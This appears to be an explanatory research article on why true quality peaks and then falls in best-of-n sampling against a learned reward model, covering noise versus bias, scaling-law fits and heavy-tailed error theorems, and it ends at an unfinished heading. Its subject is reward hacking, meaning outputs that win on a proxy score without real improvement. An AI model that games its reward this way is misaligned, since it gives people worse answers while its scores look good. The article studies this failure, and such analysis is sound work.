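# Random Noise and Systematic Bias as Causes of Declining Gold Reward in Best-of-n Sampling

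## What are best-of-n sampling, gold reward and reward-model error?

Best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling or reranking, is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each of them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This takes about n times the computation of a single answer, but it can improve the answers considerably. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce higher-scoring text. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports this result with the caveat that the best-of-64 version also got to visit many more websites.

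The scores are only estimates of quality. As n grows, the winning score rises on average, while the actual quality of the winning answer often rises to a peak and then falls. Random error in the scores could cause this fall. So could a systematic tendency to overrate certain features, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Telling these causes apart requires careful definitions, because "random" and "systematic" are less opposed here than they sound.

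### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The model that scores the answers is called a reward model. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset of such judgements. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply, which was more up to date but also longer and more careful in tone. The label records only which reply won, so a reward model has to infer from thousands of such labels which differences mattered.

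Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To build the reward model they took a language model that could already write summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training then adjusts the model so that its scores predict the human choices, under an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

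P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response the human chose, and training minimizes the average loss.

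This formula depends only on differences between scores. If every response to a prompt gained five points, no predicted probability would change, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Best-of-n does not need a fixed zero, since it uses only the order of the scores.

### Four answers and one winner

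Some terms are needed before the example. The *base policy* is the language model that writes the candidate answers. The *proxy reward* is the score from the reward model that does the selecting. The *gold reward* is whatever measure of quality a study treats as the truth. Suppose the base policy writes four answers to one question, with these invented values:

| Answer | Length in words | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold |
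|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | 40 | 1.1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| C | 60 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| D | 210 | 2.4 | 0.8 | +1.6 |

Best-of-4 returns D, although C is by far the best answer. The reward model ranks A, B and C in the correct order, and its only serious error is giving D the highest score.

If we draw one answer at random from this pool, the average gold reward is 1.00. Two draws give six possible pairs. D wins the three pairs that include it, C wins two and B wins one, for an average gold reward of (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 2.0 + 1.0)/6 = 1.23. With three draws, D wins three times out of four and the average is 1.10. With all four, the gold reward is 0.80, which is worse than picking one answer at random. As the number of draws increases from one to four, the winner's average proxy reward increases from 1.43 to 2.02, 2.28 and 2.40.

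The sequence 1.00, 1.23, 1.10, 0.80 is a small example of a *gold curve*, which gives the expected gold reward of the selected response as a function of n. Researchers estimate real gold curves similarly. They sample one large pool of answers per prompt, account for every subset of size n at once by weighting each answer according to its proxy rank, and average the result over many prompts. This uses the samples far more efficiently than running best-of-n repeatedly.

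### What can serve as gold

Nobody can measure true quality directly, so each study has to choose a substitute, and the choice affects what counts as an error.

The cheapest substitute for human opinion is a larger reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. Because scoring is automatic, they could follow the gold curve out to n = 60,000. The set-up leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If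 proxy and gold both score long answers too highly, the shared part of that mistake is not counted as error. The labels also lack the random mistakes that tired or careless annotators introduce into real training data.

For mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code, an answer key or a set of program tests can supply the gold reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of gold reward on several types of task. Polished prose can inflate a reward model's score, but not a score based on an answer key. However, as Liu and colleagues point out, correctness captures only a narrow notion of quality. It doesn't measure helpfulness, safety, tone or style, so a crisp correct solution and a rambling one both get a 1.

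Human judges come closest to what most developers care about, but they are expensive and disagree with one another. In the summarization work, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Length may also sway judges. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for the length of summaries, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries fell by about five percentage points. That drop could mean that people overrate long summaries, or that longer summaries cover more of the post.

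Researchers also disagree about whether to average gold rewards at all. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected true reward may not mean much in many practical settings, because developers train and evaluate reward models using comparisons. They instead analyse the win rate, which is how often one response beats another, and find that best-of-n is still open to reward hacking, meaning high scores without a real improvement.

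### How far selection moves the answers

Many studies plot the gold curve against a measure of how strongly best-of-n has selected, rather than against n itself. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy. It is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response is under best-of-n than under the base policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

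KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A response's quantile q is its rank by proxy reward among all the responses that the base policy might write to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws lies below q only if all n draws do, which has probability qⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile q by n·qⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the base policy is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses. Since log q averages −1/n over those responses, the divergence is log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n), or log n − (n − 1)/n.

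| n | KL in nats | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In the table, a sixtyfold increase in samples, from 1,000 to 60,000, raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have quoted it as an exact equality. For example, if a model has only two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time as n grows. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the n samples are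 unlikely to include repeats. This is true of long free-form answers at moderate n, but for one-word answers the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence.

### Error, independent noise and systematic bias

*Error* here means proxy reward minus gold reward, once both are on a common scale. Raw scores have no natural zero, so researchers have to construct that scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the base policy averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold model's confidence. These adjustments affect only how large the errors appear, not which answer best-of-n picks.

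A trained reward model is a fixed function, so answer D in the example would carry the same error of +1.6 every time it was scored. The randomness in "random error" can come from sampling, since the base policy might or might not write an answer like D. Gui and colleagues formalize it this way, treating responses as independent random draws and both score and true utility as fixed functions of the response. The randomness can also come from training, because the reward model's new output layer starts from random values, the training pairs are one of many possible samples, and some of the human labels are mistakes. Retraining with a different random seed would produce another fixed function, which might rank D third.

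*Independent noise* is error that is statistically independent of gold reward among responses to the same prompt, so knowing how good a response is doesn't help predict its error. *Systematic bias* is error that can be predicted from a feature of the response. Stiennon and colleagues found a clear bias against shorter summaries when they had people make small edits that improved summaries. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the edit also shortened the summary, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

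Independent noise and systematic bias are not opposites. Suppose that

proxy reward = gold reward + c × length,

with c positive and length in suitable units. This error is as systematic as an error can be: anyone with a word counter can predict it exactly. But suppose also that, among the base policy's answers to a given prompt, length is unrelated to quality. Then the error is independent of gold reward, and it meets the definition of independent noise in full. Replace the length term with a number from a random generator that has the same distribution, and the expected gold reward of the selected answer stays the same at every n. The gold curve cannot distinguish the two cases. What would distinguish them is the length of the winning answers, which grows with n in one case and not in the other.

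The equivalence fails if length is related to quality. Padding might make answers worse, or extra length might help up to a few hundred words and then hurt. The error and gold reward are then statistically dependent, and the error's effect on the gold curve depends on the form of that relation. Asking whether the error is noise or bias therefore combines two questions. The first is whether the error is independent of gold reward, which affects the shape of the gold curve. The second is whether a visible feature predicts the error, which affects how a developer might repair the reward model. In the table of four answers, the one very long answer has the large error, which is suspicious, but a single case cannot answer either question.

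### Goodhart's law and the puzzle

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Regressional Goodhart*, one of four types in a common taxonomy, looks the mildest. It occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus independent noise. Choosing the option with the highest proxy value then also selects for positive noise, so the option's goal value is lower than its proxy value.

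Random noise can make gold reward fall short of proxy reward without making it decline. In the simplest model, which Gao and colleagues work through, gold reward and noise both follow normal distributions. If they have equal variance, each additional point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. More noise shrinks that fraction, but it stays positive. Since the winning proxy reward rises more and more slowly as n grows, the predicted gold curve flattens but never falls. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured did fall, as many others have, though Gui and colleagues found few declines in public data with answer keys. Gao and colleagues inferred that either the noise violates the simple model's assumptions or something other than regressional Goodhart is involved.

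## Does gold reward really peak and then decline?

Researchers noticed the decline before anyone measured it carefully. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer of Reddit posts to score higher on a reward model, and asked people to compare its output with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. A year later, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar decline in best-of-n itself. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct, and used it to choose among many solutions. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. They suspected that a wider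 search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Tracing a whole curve takes many measurements of small differences, so the first detailed curves came from an experiment that used a reward model instead of human judges.

### A decline without labelling mistakes

In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, a base policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated responses to prompts covering a broad range of everyday instructions. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family. As n increased, the selected response's gold reward rose and then fell, while its proxy reward kept rising. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also made gold reward rise and then fall, though it moved much further from the base policy in KL divergence. The researchers saw visually similar results in the WebGPT setting.

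Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, because drawing the labels at random had given noisier results. Label noise therefore cannot explain this decline, though chance could still enter through the sample of training pairs.

The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as chosen by a proxy with 12 million parameters:

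| n | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

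The answer with the highest proxy score is the correct one, a sponge, at n = 10, then a tornado at larger n, and finally a pothole at n = 30,000. Gold reward goes up, down and up again. The gold model scores the pothole highest of all the answers in the table, though a person who knew the riddle would prefer the sponge.

### Where the fitted curve turns

Averaged over prompts, the gold curves for best-of-n fit a simple formula closely. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and the base policy's average gold reward set to zero,

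R(d) = d(α − βd) = αd − βd².

The coefficient α is the slope at the start, and β controls how quickly the curve bends downwards. The slope at any later point is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β).

This is the position of the peak. Putting it back into the formula gives the height:

α²/(2β) − α²/(4β) = α²/(4β).

(The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's location, not its height.) The curve returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where α − βd = 0. Beyond that point, best-of-n gives worse answers on average than a single draw.

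The return comes at exactly twice the d of the peak, so at four times the KL divergence. Since the divergence grows roughly as log n − 1, quadrupling it takes an enormous increase in samples. The fitted form implies the following:

| Peak at n | Back to the starting level at n |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 740 |
| 30 | about 46,000 |
| 100 | about 5 million |
| 1,000 | about 50 billion |

A curve that peaks at n = 100 would still keep 56% of its maximum gain at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Only a curve that peaks before about n = 32 would fall below its starting level by then. Best-of-n can therefore do clearly worse than it would have at a smaller n and still do much better than a single answer.

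Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curves followed the formula's prediction. This was a real test of the prediction, but a less severe one than it seems, because increasing n sixtyfold extended the range of d by only about 30%. The last rows of the table above extrapolate far beyond the tested range. The formula must also eventually fail if gold rewards have a lower limit, because it lets them fall indefinitely.

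A second reason for care is that any curve of this form with a positive β has a peak somewhere, even if the data it was fitted to only flatten. The fit alone is therefore not evidence of a decline, and the case for a decline depends on the measured curves having turned down within the tested range.

### How the curve changes with size and data

With the base policy and the amount of data held fixed, both coefficients change smoothly as the reward model grows, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. The coefficient β gets smaller, so the curve bends down less with larger reward models, and gold scores are better overall. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance, and left them out of the fits.

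More training data also raised gold reward and weakened the decline, but the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Training repeatedly on the same data didn't help, even though every label was correct. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold scores.

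The researchers also guessed that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this.

Gao and colleagues also compared base policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from selection before gold reward peaked. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy didn't seem to find the proxy's weaknesses any sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the larger policy's smaller gain will matter when we compare recent results on easy and hard problems.

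### What reward models did in 2025 and 2026

Later studies still find the decline, but it is far from universal. Several repeat Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trained small proxies on the preferences of an established reward model and found that gold reward peaked and then fell in some runs. A second demonstration in the same paper is not evidence on this question, because the researchers deliberately reversed the relation between proxy and gold reward among the highest-scoring responses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and values of n up to 8,192. They analyzed the height of the peak, which grows very slowly with the number of training comparisons.

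Answer keys give a more independent check. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and scored them mainly with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On MATH-500, which has harder competition problems, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. The largest drop was on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also declined with two small reward models from the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

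Part of these declines may come from formatting. The prompt told the model to put its final number after a row of hash signs. Yu and colleagues show an answer that the reward model ranked near the top of 1,000 candidates, although it got the arithmetic wrong and left out the hash signs. If the highest-scoring answers tend to ignore the format, a grader that looks for the hash signs could count some correct answers as wrong.

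The largest recent test suggests that gold reward does not decline on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Each pair has 10,000 answers, scored by reward models near the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking. For the four models whose accuracies the paper tabulates, average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, but the gains had shrunk. Doubling from 32 to 64 samples added between 0.5 and 1 percentage point, while the last doubling added between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

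| Study and reward model | Gold measure | Largest n | Shape | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Larger reward model | 60,000 | Rises, then falls | Close to d(α − βd) |
| Khalaf and colleagues, 44 million parameters | Separate reward model | Up to 12,600 | Rises, then falls in some runs | Differ between runs |
| Yu and colleagues, OpenAssistant, GSM8K | Answer key | 512 | Falls after its peak | 79.3% at peak, 71.5% at the end |
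| Yu and colleagues, OpenAssistant, MATH-500 | Answer key | 512 | Falls after its peak | 11.5% at peak, 8.5% at the end |
| Yu and colleagues, OpenAssistant, BIG-Bench Hard | Answer key | 512 | Collapses | 17.3% at peak, 1.7% at the end |
| Yano and colleagues, Skywork-V2 1.7B, all problems | Checks of correctness | 8,192 | Still rising slowly | 32.6% at n = 32, 37.3% at the end |
| Yano and colleagues, Skywork-V2 4B, all problems | Checks of correctness | 8,192 | Nearly flat at the end | 33.1% at n = 32, 37.5% at the end |
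| Yano and colleagues, Skywork-V2 8B, all problems | Checks of correctness | 8,192 | Still rising | 33.5% at n = 32, 39.5% at the end |
| Yano and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, all problems | Checks of correctness | 8,192 | Still rising slowly | 31.5% at n = 32, 34.3% at the end |

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on many individual problems falls. Yano and colleagues isolated the problems on which they saw reward hacking. On those problems, accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 15.7% at n = 32 to a peak of 16.2% at n = 256, then fell to 4.9% at n = 8,192. Accuracy with the 1.7-billion and 4-billion Skywork models peaked at n = 256 and n = 512, respectively. With the fourth model, accuracy on its set of such problems was already falling from n = 32. The three Skywork peaks are fairly close to the turning point of n = 400 that Cobbe and colleagues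 reported five years earlier.

Those figures don't establish the typical effect of a large n, because the researchers picked the problems for showing a decline. The end of the curve also depends on very few answers. A draw of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 contains the single answer that the reward model scores highest more than half the time, so accuracy on a problem at that end depends largely on whether this one answer is right. If we collect the problems where it's wrong, their average accuracy will fall steeply, even if other problems improve by more. Such problems certainly exist, but the subset doesn't show how common they are.

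The small Skywork models had declined by n = 512 in one study, while larger ones from the same series were still improving at 8,192 in another. The size of the reward model may explain the difference, which would fit what Gao and colleagues found. The room for improvement may also matter. On GSM8K the best accuracy was near 80%, so there were few wrong answers left to correct and many right ones that selection could replace with wrong ones. In the broader collection, accuracy at n = 32 was only about a third, and a wider search could still find correct answers to hard problems. The studies also used different language models and prompts, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. None of the recent studies tests the private reward models of the large AI companies.

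It is harder to tell whether the declining curves end below their starting level than whether they fall, because Yu and colleagues' main results give the peak and the value at n = 512 but not the value for a single draw. The BIG-Bench Hard curve almost certainly ends below its start. To end above it, the curve would have had to begin below 1.7%, climb more than tenfold, and then lose nearly all of the gain. The GSM8K and MATH-500 curves could end above or below their starts, since a curve can lose eight points from its peak and still be ahead of a single draw. Yano and colleagues' averages almost certainly end above their start. They rose throughout the range from n = 32 to n = 8,192, and on 89% of the problems correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones, which usually makes the first few extra samples helpful.

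## Can independent noise make gold reward fall?

Independent noise can make gold reward fall as n grows, but only if the noise has an unusual shape, and it can never push gold reward below the average for a single draw. Error that depends on gold reward has neither limit. Both results come from examining how gold reward varies along the proxy's ranking. Whether a declining curve ends above or below its starting level is therefore a clue to the cause of the decline.

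### The slope of the regression curve

Take one prompt and sort every response the base policy might write by its proxy reward. The regression curve m(q) is the average gold reward of the responses at quantile q. Since best-of-n weights quantile q by n·qⁿ⁻¹, the gold curve is

G(n) = ∫ m(q) · n·qⁿ⁻¹ dq,

with q running from 0 to 1. One more sample changes the weight at q from n·qⁿ⁻¹ to (n + 1)·qⁿ. The difference between these weights is the derivative of qⁿ⁺¹ − qⁿ, and integration by parts moves that derivative onto m:

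G(n + 1) − G(n) = ∫ m′(q) · qⁿ(1 − q) dq.

The boundary terms vanish because qⁿ(1 − q) is zero at q = 0 and q = 1. With Gaussian noise, m grows without limit as q approaches 1, but slowly enough that the identity still holds.

The factor qⁿ(1 − q) is never negative, so the gold curve cannot fall if the regression curve never slopes down. The factor is largest at q = n/(n + 1). For the step from n = 100 to n = 101, about 97% of its weight lies on the top 5% of responses. At large n, then, gold reward falls only if the regression curve slopes down near the top, because its slope elsewhere has little effect.

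For example, suppose m rises in a straight line over the bottom 90% of responses and falls equally steeply over the top 10%. The downward slope outweighs the upward slope in the integral only from n = 15 onwards, so gold reward peaks at n = 15. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the identity also holds for regression curves averaged over many prompts.

Khalaf and colleagues derived a version of this condition that treats n as continuous. The gold curve is level where

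∫ m(q) · (1 + n log q) · qⁿ⁻¹ dq = 0.

The factor 1 + n log q changes sign at q = e^(−1/n), which for n = 100 is about the 99th percentile. The curve starts to fall when the responses above that quantile no longer have a higher weighted average gold reward than those below it.

They also state that the gold curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative gold reward. This is too strong, but the gold curve never has more turning points than the regression curve, so a regression curve with a single peak gives at most one peak in gold reward. For a counterexample to the stronger claim, suppose m rises from 0 to 1 over the bottom half of responses, falls to 0.51 at the 99th percentile, and rises again to 0.61 at the top. The identity then gives a gold curve that rises from n = 1 to 2, falls from 20 to 21, and rises from 1,000 to 1,001.

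### Gaussian noise

Write V for gold reward, Z for noise and U = V + Z for proxy reward, with V and Z independent. Gao and colleagues proved that the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[Z]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(Z)).

The formula requires V to be normally distributed. It is exact if Z is also normal. If Z instead always lies within a small distance δ of its mean, the formula is approximate, and its error shrinks faster than the variance of Z as δ goes to zero.

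The fraction on the right is the share of proxy variance that comes from gold reward. When V and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, the share is one half, and the selected response has these average rewards:

| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Each additional sample raises gold reward by less, but the total gain has no upper limit, because the highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n). If the noise has nine times the variance of gold reward, the gold values at n = 10, 100 and 1,000 are lower, at 0.49, 0.79 and 1.03.

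The gold rewards in the table lie almost on a straight line through the origin when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence, at 0.92 to 0.95 points of gold reward per unit of d. With Gaussian noise, fitting the formula d(α − βd) would therefore give a β close to zero, unlike fitting it to the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

When gold reward is normal, there is also a simple expression for the slope under noise of any shape. Differentiating E[V | U = u] with respect to u gives

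slope = 1 − Var(V | U = u)/Var(V).

Gold reward rises with the score wherever learning the score reduces our uncertainty about gold reward, and falls wherever it increases that uncertainty. In the equal-variance Gaussian case, learning the score halves the variance of gold reward, so the slope of gold reward against the score is one half everywhere. If the noise always stays within δ of its mean, the score determines gold reward to within δ, and the slope is positive everywhere as long as δ is smaller than the standard deviation of gold reward.

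A score can increase uncertainty about a response's quality when the score has two very different explanations, such as an excellent response with ordinary noise or an ordinary response with enormous noise.

### Log-concave noise never causes a fall

Gaussian noise is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density always curves downwards or runs straight. Uniform, logistic and exponential noise are also log-concave. With any log-concave noise and any distribution of gold reward that has a finite mean, the gold curve never falls.

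To prove this, compare two scores u < u′. Let f be the density of the noise. Moving from the lower score to the higher one multiplies the relative probability of each gold value v by f(u′ − v)/f(u − v). If g is the slope of log f, the logarithm of that ratio changes with v at the rate

g(u − v) − g(u′ − v).

Log-concavity means that g never increases. Since u − v is smaller than u′ − v, the rate is never negative. A higher score therefore shifts probability towards better responses, which statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio property. The average gold reward at u′ is then at least as high as at u, so the regression curve never slopes down. By the identity, the gold curve never does either.

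This also applies when an answer key determines gold reward. Gold reward then takes only two values, and independent noise means that correct responses have the same score distribution as incorrect ones, shifted up by a constant. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, Yano and colleagues show that accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. The error rate shrinks slowly, roughly as e^(−k√(2 log n)), where k is the gap between the two average scores divided by their spread. With a perfect selector, which fails only when none of the responses is correct, the error rate shrinks exponentially in n. With noisy scores and k = 1, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 cuts the error rate only to between a quarter and a third of its previous value.

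Exponential noise lies on the edge of the log-concave family, since the logarithm of its density is a straight line. Suppose the noise has density λe^(−λz) for positive z, and gold reward is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Given a score u, the density of gold reward at v is proportional to

e^(−v²/(2σ²)) · e^(−λ(u − v)), for v up to u.

Completing the square turns this into a normal density with mean λσ² and variance σ², cut off above u. As u grows, the effect of the cut-off vanishes and average gold reward levels off at λσ². With λ = σ = 1, responses at the 90th percentile of proxy reward average 0.92 in gold reward, and those at the 99th percentile average within 0.001 of the limit of 1. Selecting harder after that doesn't lower average gold reward, but barely raises it. The noise here has the same variance as in the Gaussian table, where gold reward reached 2.29 at n = 1,000, so the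 shape of the noise distribution can matter as much as its variance.

When an answer key determines gold reward, exponential noise with rate λ keeps accuracy below 100%. If the gap between correct and incorrect scores is Δ, a high score multiplies the odds of correctness by at most e^(λΔ). If λΔ = 2, a base policy that is right 30% of the time would level off at about 76%. A gold curve that flattens out is therefore compatible with purely random error.

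### Rare large errors and heavy tails

Noise outside the log-concave family can make gold reward fall, and it doesn't need to be exotic. Suppose a reward model has a glitch that adds 10 points to one response in a hundred, regardless of quality, and makes no other error. This noise is bounded and independent of gold reward, and its variance is 0.99, almost the same as in the previous examples. With normal gold reward of variance 1, the three kinds of noise give these gold curves:

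| Noise | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| Exponential | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare glitch | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.50 |

At small n, the sample rarely contains a glitched response, and the reward model almost always picks the best response. Gold reward peaks at about 1.54 near n = 25. By n = 100, the sample probably contains a glitched response, which the reward model ranks above all the others regardless of its quality. Gold reward falls to a minimum of about 0.8 near n = 230. After that, the sample usually contains several glitched responses, the reward model picks the best of them, and gold reward rises again.

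Heavy-tailed noise prevents this recovery, because larger samples keep producing larger errors. A standard example is Cauchy noise, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + z²) and falls so slowly that the noise has no finite variance. A response with a score of 30 could be an average one with gold reward 0 and noise of 30, or an outstanding one with gold reward 3 and noise of 27. Under Cauchy noise, an error of 27 is only about 1.2 times as probable as an error of 30, so the response is probably average, because average responses are much more common. Under Gaussian noise of variance 1, the smaller error would be about e⁸⁵ times as probable, which would more than make up for the rarity of outstanding responses.

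To find the regression curve at a large score u, note that the noise density f changes little over the range of plausible gold values, so f(u − v) ≈ f(u) − v·f′(u). For gold reward with mean 0 and variance σ², this gives

E[V | U = u] ≈ −σ² · f′(u)/f(u) ≈ 2σ²/u.

The typical winning proxy reward grows in proportion to n, while the average gold reward eventually falls as 2πσ²/n, approaching that of a random draw. With σ = 1, average gold reward is 0 for a single draw, 0.24 for the better of two, about 0.06 at n = 100 and 0.006 at n = 1,000.

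Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this happens for a wide class of noise. Their theorem requires V and Z to be independent and V to have a finite mean. It also places two conditions on the tails:

- Z is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. In the limit of large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x twice as often as one draw does. A huge total almost always comes from one huge draw.
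- The tail of V is much lighter than the tail of Z. For some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(Z > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as the threshold t rises. This outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart", and it means that extreme selection on the proxy does not improve the expected goal value.

The theorem concerns a response drawn at random from those above a threshold, whereas best-of-n takes the highest of a sample. For n of at least 2, best-of-n is equivalent to choosing a random threshold quantile t with density n(n − 1)·tⁿ⁻²(1 − t) and then picking at random among the responses above it. As n grows, the threshold moves to the top of the ranking, so the gold curve has the same limit as in the theorem.

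Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse for very light tails. If P(Z > t + 1)/P(Z > t) goes to zero and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without bound. This theorem describes only the far end of the curve. The glitch example meets its conditions if the noise also has a small Gaussian component, but gold reward still falls by nearly half before it grows without bound.

They tested both theorems in a simulation with n up to 65,536 and 100 trials per setting. Gold reward had a standard deviation of 2 and the noise usually had a standard deviation of 1, so gold reward accounted for 80% of the proxy's variance. With normal noise, gold reward kept increasing as n grew. They then tried heavy-tailed noise from a lognormal distribution and from Student t-distributions with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, each with two distributions of gold reward. In five of these six combinations,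 gold reward rose and then began to fall between about n = 100 and n = 1,000. The paper reports a peak near n = 100,000 for the sixth, which is beyond the stated maximum of 65,536. With noise from the Lévy distribution, which has a heavier tail than the Cauchy distribution, gold reward stayed close to zero at every n.

The simulated peaks between 100 and 1,000 are near several of the real ones, so the location of a peak cannot rule out heavy-tailed noise. The simulation also shows that a decline over a practical range of n need not continue as n goes to infinity. One of the five combinations pairs lognormal noise with gold reward from a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. The gold distribution has the heavier tail far enough out, so the theorem's second tail condition fails, and selection would favour quality again at some enormous n.

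Random, independent error can therefore make gold reward peak and then decline, even when the proxy is accurate on ordinary responses. Whether this counts as regressional Goodhart depends partly on the definition. The errors of real reward models determine whether it happens in practice.

### Do reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

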